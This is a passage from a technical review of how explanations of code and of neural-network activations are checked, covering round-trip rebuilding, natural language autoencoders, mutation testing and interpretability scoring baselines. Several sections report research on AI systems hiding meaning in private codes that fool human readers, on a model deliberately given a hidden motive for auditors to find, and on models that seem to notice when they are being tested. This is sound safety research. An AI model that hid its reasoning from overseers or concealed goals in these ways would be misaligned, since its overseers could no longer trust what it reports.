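Only the first attempt tests the specification as the model wrote it. PROOF then uses the failing tests to correct both the code and the specification, so the 100% score is for a specification revised using the same tests that measure it. A stricter check would rebuild the code from the revised specification and run tests that weren't used in the repairs.

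The 0% score for Pytest is too harsh. Pytest's parts depend on each other so closely that a few errors can make every test fail, and three rival systems also scored below 1% on their first attempts.

On Seaborn, the rivals reached only 39% to 60% after two repairs. Human raters found that the four systems' descriptions differed little in faithfulness but much more in completeness. The rivals' descriptions were apparently mostly true but left out details that a model needed to rebuild the code. Length didn't make up for these gaps. One rival wrote 550,000 words about Seaborn, more than four times as many as PROOF. Even PROOF's specification has about five words for each non-blank line of code, which makes it closer to a translation than a summary.

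All three projects are popular and open-source, so the model may partly remember their code. The rivals' poor first attempts suggest that memory alone isn't enough, but rebuilding from a nearly empty specification would directly measure how much memory contributes. A model is unlikely to have memorised an insurer's private COBOL, but the insurer may have no test suite, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on one.

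### Comparing code, comments and formal annotations

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks three accounts of the same function against each other: the code, a prose comment, and formal annotations that state its precondition and postcondition. The Dafny verifier first tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. In five further checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. It compares code by running it on five inputs, annotations by trying to prove them equivalent in Dafny, and comments by having GPT-4 judge whether they mean the same thing.

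Rebuilding can expose a contract that is sound but too weak, such as "the premium is at most 5,000". A program written from that contract alone might always return 0, and it would fail the comparison with the original.

The researchers tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four incorrect variants of each. With up to ten tries at each check, it accepted 52 of the correct programs (87%) and none of the 240 incorrect variants. The table gives the share of variants that each kind of rebuilding rejected.

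| Rebuilding | Comment wrong | Annotations too weak | Comment and annotations both too weak | Code and annotations changed, comment not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from annotations | 5% | 27% | 35% | 45% |
| Annotations from comment | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Comment from annotations | 57% | 22% | 7% | 45% |
| Comment from code | 90% | 0% | 72% | 67% |
| Code from comment | 62% | 7% | 30% | 92% |

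Some rejections were accidental, since rebuilding annotations from comments also rejected 12% of the correct programs, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. The 0% is expected because weakening the annotations leaves the code and the comment in agreement.

The 7% is more worrying. GPT-4 tended to accept two comments as equivalent unless they contradicted each other, so it often overlooked omissions. It might well treat "base rate times risk factor" and "base rate times risk factor, up to 5,000" as equivalent. Dafny accepts two sets of annotations only if it can prove them equivalent, and the check that uses Dafny was the most effective for three of the four kinds of error.

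Clover also found real mistakes. It rejected nine of the 33 programs in a separate collection, and six of those nine were wrong. But a consistency check can't detect an error that all three accounts share, such as the cap mistyped as 500.

### Translating back without seeing the requirement

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares a formal statement with the English requirement behind it in two steps. One model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. The first model is not shown the requirement because it may read the requirement's meaning into the formal statement. One contract in the data, for a function meant to remove the first element of a list, specified removing the last instead. The blind translation described the result as all elements except the last, which made the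 error easy to spot.

The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. In about a third of the pairs, they had rewritten the formal statement without changing its meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by noticing edits. The scores are balanced accuracy over matching and mismatching pairs.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
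| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Blind translation, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Blind translation, judge sees only English | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement over the second row came from fewer false alarms. Blind translation caught slightly more mismatches in Dafny (94.5% against 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% against 95.9%). Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the share of mismatches caught by 6 to 9 points.

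The benefit also depends on the judge, and translating back may add little when the judge is strong. For the weakest judge, the two-step method raised accuracy by up to 27 points over a single question. For the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it scored within a point of a single question with the same list. In these comparisons the judge could see the formal statement, which was the less accurate variant for the main judge. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with DeepSeek-V3 in which the round trip did worse than direct judgement, with an F1 score of 0.65 against 0.85.

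An engineer could check a COBOL summary the same way, by having a second model describe the code without seeing the summary. The evidence so far covers only single contracts and theorem statements, which are much shorter than most COBOL programs.

### How much depends on the reader

A successful round trip may show only that one model can interpret another's explanations. Two copies of a model share the same tendencies, so if one copy's explanation mentions "the usual premium formula", the other may add a cap that no human would infer from those words. The score also depends on the models' skill. PROOF's first attempt at Seaborn passed 83.5% of the tests with Claude 5 Sonnet, 72.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.7% with GPT-5.5.

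An independent reader, such as a person or another company's model, is less likely to share the habits of the model that wrote the explanation. Allamanis and colleagues chose to use one model both to describe the code and to rebuild it, because a different reader might misunderstand a perfectly good description. Success with an independent reader is therefore more convincing, but a failure could be due to either the description or the reader.

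Running the rebuilt program means the comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgment of whether the program looks right, but the comparison is only as reliable as the tests.

Neither precaution prevents copying. A model could paste the whole program into its description, and the reader would rebuild it perfectly without any explanation. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely with ordinary models but warn that it could easily develop in a model trained to maximise the round-trip score. Their 128-character limit makes copying harder, but 128 characters are too few to describe every rule of a large program.

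### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models on exactly this kind of score, but for activations instead of code. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic announced in May 2026, consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

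```
error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
```

To judge whether an error is large, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and doing no better than guessing the average gives 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

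These formulas don't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the verbaliser's output turned into gibberish while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. Training both halves of the NLA on these guesses brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from ordinary prose. Paraphrasing the finished text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so there is little sign that the text contains a hidden code.

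The researchers also used the text to change a model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the line break already mentions a rabbit. They edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ between them to the model's activation, with α setting the strength:

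```
new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖
```

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt vector had no effect on Opus 4.6. The successful edits still show that the activation influences the rhyme, because they changed the model's own output.

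### False claims and outside checks

The NLA's text for the rabbit couplet also quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report many such invented details. Claims about the general theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

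*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, reports that the company's researchers handle this problem by reading the texts for themes and trying to confirm anything important by other methods. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the reply began. The team searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

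NLAs also helped in a test with a model that Anthropic had given a hidden motive. AI auditors with an NLA uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. An NLA can help auditors decide where to look even if many of its statements are false.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) argues that reconstruction can't test the most important part of such an explanation. For example, an explanation might be that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right vector. If someone replaced the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change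 only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector, regardless of whether the claim was true.

In the rabbit experiment, editing the description changed what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. According to the essay, "mouse" just picks out a different vector, and researchers had to intervene to find out what that vector does. This seems right, and it means that researchers can test an NLA's claims about a model's reasoning, but only by intervening for each one.

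Even that may not be enough for some claims. Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. These signs appeared more often on test transcripts and tended to appear less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. The essay points out that a state that merely tracks how artificial a prompt looks would show the same pattern. It recommends separating the part of a text that identifies an activation from the part that describes what it does, and treating the second part as a hypothesis until it survives an intervention.

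### Experiments with altered claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter by changing single claims in texts from an NLA for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. The full texts reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses information that is known to be present. Some of the details may not have been in the activation at all.

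Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose contents were fully known. The two halves developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes, which is direct evidence that an independent reader is useful. The separate reconstructor still used the true claims, but it relied on only 8% to 23% of the coded wording, compared with 53% to 89% for the original.

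*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a text means what it appears to mean. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "California" for "Texas" and "Texas" for "California", and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every score would stay the same, but a human reader would misunderstand every mention of either state.

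Denamganaï then tested what readers can learn from real NLA texts. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent false ones that differed in one or two claims. A score of 0% means a reader did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. For Qwen, readers scored 58% to 74% at recognising which conversation a text came from. When a language model used the NLA texts to pick the true account from the false ones, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. It scored 92% to 100% when it could read the conversation itself.

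Private codes don't explain the poor result for Qwen, because a reconstructor from a different family of NLAs did no worse than the original one. In another experiment, the activation contained information that the NLA's texts left out. A simple classifier could tell from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the texts never mentioned the hint. Both models are small, so NLAs for larger models may do better.

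The warm start also has a lasting effect. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers had Claude write false guesses for the warm start of a Qwen NLA. After the main training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. In another run, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in every guess, and training removed nearly all of these remarks. Training therefore removed irrelevant remarks much more effectively than false ones.

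### A code summary with the same fault

A code summary can fail in the same way. Suppose a model summarises an old date routine as "the standard Gregorian leap-year test, which returns true for every year divisible by 4". A second model recognises the routine from its name, so it can ignore the stated rule and write the usual version, in which 1900 is not a leap year. If the original also handles 1900 correctly, the two programs agree on every test, even though the only rule in the summary is false.

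This is less likely with the insurer's program. No reader could infer a cap of 5,000 from the name of the calculation, so the rebuilt program will lack the cap unless the summary includes it. The risk is greatest for familiar routines and for famous projects such as Flask. An NLA's reconstructor is more like the reader who knows the leap-year test, because it began as a copy of the model under study and was trained on thousands of the verbaliser's texts.

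An engineer can catch the leap-year error by testing the rule separately, as in document testing. The summary's rule gives "true" for 1900, but the program returns "false". The engineer could also delete the name and have the reader rebuild the routine from the rule alone. To run a similar test on an activation, researchers have to intervene on it, as in the swap of Texas for California, and design a new intervention for each claim.

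## Using wrong explanations to test the checks

A check that accepts the false leap-year summary gives no sign that anything is wrong. To find out what a check misses, someone has to give it known errors. Software engineers do this in mutation testing, where they make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate error, and count how many copies their tests catch. Researchers can do the same with explanations by altering a true description and seeing whether its score falls.

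### Mutation testing

Each altered copy is a mutant. Software usually produces mutants from fixed patterns, such as replacing "equals" with "does not equal", an example from *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). As *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines it, a test suite kills a mutant if at least one test produces a different output on the mutant than on the original. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input. No test could kill them, so the score leaves them out:

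```
mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
```

Suppose the insurer has two tests for the premium program, one with a base rate of 2,000 and a risk factor of 1.5, the other with 1,200 and 1.0. Neither reaches the cap. An engineer makes five mutants, then adds a third test with a base rate of 4,000 and a risk factor of 1.5.

| Mutant | Killed by the first two tests | Killed by all three |
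|---|---|---|
| Adds the two numbers instead of multiplying | Yes | Yes |
| Applies the cap below 5,000 instead of above | Yes | Yes |
| Has no cap | No | Yes |
| Sets capped premiums to 500 | No | Yes |
| Applies the cap at 5,000 or above | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent because replacing a premium of exactly 5,000 with 5,000 changes nothing. The first two tests therefore kill two of the other four mutants and score 50%, and the third test raises the score to 100%. But that score covers only the planted errors. The tests would still miss a mutant that applies the cap only above 5,500, because the third policy's uncapped premium of 6,000 exceeds both limits.

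No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because equivalence is undecidable in general. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language model looks for likely equivalents. Meta's engineers review only the tests that kill a mutant, so any equivalents the model misses waste computing time but don't add to the engineers' work.

Engineers should compare a surviving mutant with what the program is supposed to do before they treat it as equivalent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) shows that assuming every surviving mutant is equivalent gives any test suite a perfect score, however bad the suite is. With the first two tests, this assumption would remove the mutant without a cap and the one with a cap of 500, and the score would rise from 50% to 100% without any improvement in the tests.

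A high mutation score also doesn't reliably predict how many real bugs a suite will find. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research in which the relationship was weak after controlling for the number of tests. The surviving mutants are often more useful than the score because they show which tests are missing. For example, if the mutant without a cap survives, an engineer knows to write a test for the cap.

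### Specifications that pass every test

Mutants can also measure whether a specification is complete. The mined rules, which cap the premium at 5,000 and at the base rate times the risk factor, are sound. But for a base rate of 2,000 and a risk factor of 1.5, the mutant that adds the two numbers returns 2,001.50, which also satisfies both rules, so the rules are incomplete.

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle from 420 Python and Java methods in 121 open-source projects. A language model receives a method's code, its documentation or both, and writes postconditions for the method. The postconditions count as correct if the original method never violates them during the project's tests. They count as complete if they are correct and every mutant violates at least one of them.

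Some of the mutants came from standard patterns, such as returning nothing instead of a value. For others, GPT-4o mini rewrote a condition, a loop header or a method call to introduce an error. The methods have about 24 mutants each on average. The table shows how often the models' postconditions were correct and complete, averaged over the two languages and three kinds of input.

| Model | Correct, one try | Complete, one try | Correct at least once in five | Complete at least once in five |
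|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 39.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 22.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 20.4% | 6.4% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so a benchmark that measured only correctness would rank Claude higher, which is the wrong order for anyone who needs a full description. Newer models would score higher on both. A postcondition that misses even one of 24 mutants counts as incomplete, so the percentages don't mean that the postconditions missed most of what the methods do.

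Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that survived GPT-5's and Claude's correct postconditions. In 78% of the cases, the postconditions specified too little about the returned value, for instance only its type or a rough range. Over a third of the 50 cases involved something as simple as a single number. Many COBOL programs are thousands of lines long, and postconditions were less often complete for longer methods. When Claude was given only the code, 38.8% of its postconditions were complete for methods under 20 lines, but only 7.6% for methods of 40 lines or more.

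The benchmark probably overstates completeness, because Zhang and Zhai discarded every mutant that passed the project's own tests. This removes equivalent mutants, but also real errors that the tests can't detect. The tests had to run at least 90% of a method's lines, so a 30-line method could still have a cap that no test reaches. A mutant without the cap would pass the tests and be discarded, so postconditions that never mention the cap could count as complete.

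### Summaries of altered code

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, used mutants to test the model that writes the explanation. They had a model summarise a program, altered the program, and asked for a new summary in a fresh session. People then compared the two summaries to try to identify the change.

In one example, a method returned the first item of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest item first, and the mutant returned the last item. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest item, apparently because it recognised a familiar method and described what such methods usually do.

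On 150 mutants of short programs written by people, GPT-4's summaries reflected the change 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2's 85.3%. On a separate set of artificial programs, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs with several classes running in parallel. In some failures, the summaries of the original and the mutant were both true but too general to mention the altered line, which might not matter to a reader who wanted only an overview.

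These experiments test how a model summarises code, but testing a check requires an explanation known to be false. An engineer can easily get one by altering the program and keeping the old summary. Khatib and colleagues describe earlier work in which Li and others did this with human-written descriptions, then asked language models to spot the inconsistency. For the premium program, an engineer could delete the cap from a copy of the code and see whether document testing still accepts "capped at 5,000".

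### Altered labels for neurons

In interpretability, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scoring formulas themselves. Its example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. As before, recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

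| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct explanation is "pet", recall gives the same score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all the wrong explanations.

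Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They start with labels that record which inputs contain the correct concept. The Missing Labels Test deletes about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. It must also pass on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

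The table gives the share of real neurons, from vision and language models, for which the score fell.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
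| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Only the first five of the 18 measures tested passed. Most of the others failed because many neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and an explanation fits those 100 plus another 100 on which the neuron doesn't fire. The explanation is correct for all 100 active passages and 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 99.95%, but its IoU is only 50%.

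Correlation passes on a random sample but fails when half of the examples are the neuron's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's test of its explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why explanations that scored high in OpenAI's test later did badly on F1. Showing people only the strongest examples has a similar fault, because it measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore asks its human raters about a wider range of inputs and uses correlation.

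The two tests are easy to pass, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. A drop of 0.001 is enough to pass, and nobody would notice a drop that small in a list of scores. The earlier explanation that left out "won't stop" still had a correlation of 0.97, which most researchers would probably accept. Cosine similarity has the further problem that it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

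### Rules that never read the explanation

Even with a sound formula, a test doesn't work if its items give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen checked for this with explanation-free rules, which use information about how a test item was built but not the explanation or the text.

The main example is fuzzing, in which a model judges whether marked words fit an explanation. Neuronpedia stores the results of many such tests, which typically use 20 passages that activate a feature and five that don't. In an active passage, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in the average active passage, rounded up. Inactive passages therefore get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9, because that count includes tokens below the 30% threshold.

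A rule can therefore label a passage "active" whenever its number of marks differs from the number given to inactive passages. In one stored test, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so this rule got all 25 right. Over 1,001 tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

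Chen had to tell this rule how many marks the inactive passages get. A second rule, which used only the unlabelled marks in each test, still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the models. The second rule did not clearly beat the models on a much smaller set of Gemma tests. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. The reconstruction reproduced the order of items in all 2,030 stored tests, which is good evidence that it is right.

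OpenAI's simulation test gives away information in a different way, because its files list the five passages that activate a neuron most strongly before the others. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions based on the explanations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this rule.

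To test whether the models exploit this giveaway, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that inactive passages had the same patterns of marks as active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used another clue, the position of the marks. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage when the middle token was unmarked.

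Chen also built a cleaner simulation test from ordinary web text, cutting 64-token passages at random points so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. The scorers were Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The explanations clearly helped both models on these passages. Across 49 features, Jev's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it was given the real explanation and 0.013 when it was given another feature's explanation. Llama's correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

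Chen proposes that researchers publish the best explanation-free score next to every model's score, and treat the latter as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

```
score with the real explanation     >  best explanation-free score
score with a shuffled explanation   ≤  best explanation-free score
```

The stored fuzzing tests fail the first condition, because 0.838 is below 0.969. On the web text, the best rule that always picks the same position scores 0.015, so Jev's scores of 0.331 and 0.013 meet both conditions.

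These results concern the level of the scores, and Chen does not show that any published ranking of features or autoencoders is wrong. When Jev scored 49 features on both the stored passages and the web text, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.732. Removing the giveaway in the marks barely changed the one published difference between autoencoders that Chen could retest. The evidence that rankings are unaffected is weak, though, because Chen's test for distorted rankings did not flag any of 200 trials in which a clue was deliberately planted in real data, so it could easily have missed a real problem.

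### Scores for untrained networks

Another control keeps the scoring method and replaces the network with one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain the features and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In many settings, especially for the larger models, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models.

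The explanations of the random networks could still be accurate, because a network with random weights responds to the same word in a similar way each time and so can have features that fire on one particular word. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance, which also suggests that the high scores didn't come from giveaways in the test items. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. A high score can show that a description fits a feature without showing that the network learned anything interesting.

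In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on using single features to recognise concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They also matched the fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72) on an editing test, which changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone.

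The best restricted version was only partly random. Its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept recognition was less affected, possibly because a few of the more than 70,000 features will match any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than of sparse autoencoders.

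*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general argument from results like these. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that an explanation of a network is likewise a statistical estimate from limited data, and that researchers should report how uncertain it is and test it against alternatives, such as a network with random weights.

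The basic test applies the whole method to several random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

```
p = (1 + random networks scoring at least as high) / (1 + random networks tried)
```

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

The paper applied this test to BERT, using simple classifiers that read a film review's sentiment from each layer's activations. Every layer's classifier did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those for 100 randomised copies of BERT. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words alone, but training didn't detectably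 add to it.

Beating a random network rules out only one of many alternatives. If 85 circuits reproduce a trained network's answers, all 85 could easily pass this check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem and recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

### A standard set of wrong neuron explanations

Shuffled explanations are very easy to reject. A scorer that can tell the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" from one about football positions may still overlook that the first leaves out "won't". Interpretability researchers could build a shared collection of explanations with small, known errors, like the mutants used in software testing. Oikarinen and colleagues altered labels instead of wording, Chen swapped whole explanations, and Dingeto changed single claims to test how an autoencoder's reconstructor used them.

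For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the collection might contain these versions:

| Change | Altered explanation | Text that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "stop" after "don't" | "we won't stop" |
| Too broad | "stop" in any context | "the bus stop" |
| Wrong context | "stop" after "do" or "will" | "they will stop" |
| Wrong word | "start" after "don't" or "won't" | "don't start" |
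| False addition | "stop" after "don't" or "won't", or on road signs | "a stop sign" |
| Reworded only | "stop" when it follows "won't" or "don't" | None |

The last version, which only rewords the explanation, is the equivalent mutant. It matters because rewording an explanation can change its score, especially in fuzzing, as van der Ben and colleagues found. If the rewording lowers a score from 90% to 86% and the version that is too broad scores 88%, that doesn't count as catching the error. A scorer's mutation score would be the share of wrong versions that it scores lower than the rewording.

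The collection should also include explanations that are right about when a neuron fires but wrong about how it affects the output. No test based on activations alone could catch these errors, so they would show which checks need an intervention.

The hardest part is finding true explanations to alter. Most descriptions of neurons are approximate, and an altered version could be more accurate than the original. Researchers would have to confirm each error by running the network on text where the two versions lead to different predictions. If they used the scorer to identify the wrong versions, they would repeat the mistake of assuming that every surviving mutant is equivalent to the original program.

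### Baselines for code documentation

Benchmarks for code documentation could adopt Chen's rule by publishing the score of text that requires no understanding of the program. This too is only a proposal. LegacyCodeBench already gives no credit for executed claims to documentation too vague to test, but that sets a low minimum. Three baselines would be more demanding:

1. An empty template with the expected headings and a suitable reading level would show how much of the score for form comes free.
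2. Documentation of a different program, with the variable names replaced, would play the part of a shuffled explanation.
3. A short script could turn each calculation and condition into a sentence that the benchmark's patterns recognise.

For the premium program, the script would write "PREMIUM is calculated by multiplying BASE-RATE by RISK-FACTOR" and "When PREMIUM exceeds 5000, PREMIUM is set to 5000". Both sentences can be checked, and together they are accurate. For a 5,000-line program, the script would produce a document about as hard to follow as the code. If the script scored close to 90%, the five tools' scores of 86% to 92% would be poor evidence of how well they explain anything.

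Planted errors would also show how much a known mistake lowers the score. Suppose documentation makes 20 testable claims, all true, and an engineer changes the cap in one of them from 5,000 to 50,000. Even if the benchmark catches the error, the score for executed claims falls only to 95%, and the total falls by only 2.5 points. An insurer that relied on the total could easily overlook a mistake that affects its most expensive policies.

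Scoring by a language model can hide errors in the same way. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) includes instructions for a model that judges whether COBOL code matches a written description. The judge starts at 100 points and deducts five if the code fails to carry out the program's main purpose. A program with that fault alone would score 95, higher than the 90 given to an otherwise correct program with two misspelled commands.

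## Trials in which the right explanation is known

A deliberately wrong explanation is useful only if someone has a true one to alter, and for most neural networks and undocumented programs nobody does. Researchers can instead build a system from a known explanation, or take a documented system and remove the documentation. They then ask a person or a model to explain the system, and compare the answer with the original explanation. An insurer could do this with the premium program by deleting every comment that mentions the cap and asking a model to describe the code.

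These trials measure how good the explainer is. A model that recovers 90% of the hidden rules in a trial may still miss a rule in the next program, so each new explanation needs its own checks.

### Functions with hidden exceptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions built for such trials. A language model can run each function on any input but can't read its code. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. Others do arithmetic, edit text, or measure how closely a word relates to a topic such as road transport.

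The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. It often described the general behaviour but missed a local exception. Agents also tended to start by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. Giving GPT-4 a few relevant examples at the start raised its success on topic functions from 56% to 89%.

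GPT-4 is far behind current models, but its results still show how much the scoring method matters. For functions that edit text, GPT-4's code scored 23% when the researchers compared its outputs with the real ones. Its prose descriptions of the same functions scored 82%, because the test was easier. A judge model read each description and picked the example that matched it from a set of three, where the other two came from different functions. Guessing would score 33%, and even a vague description can rule out an unrelated example. When a function had an exception for certain countries or gemstones, only two of the ten test items involved it, so a description that omitted the exception could still score about 80%.

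### Networks compiled from programs

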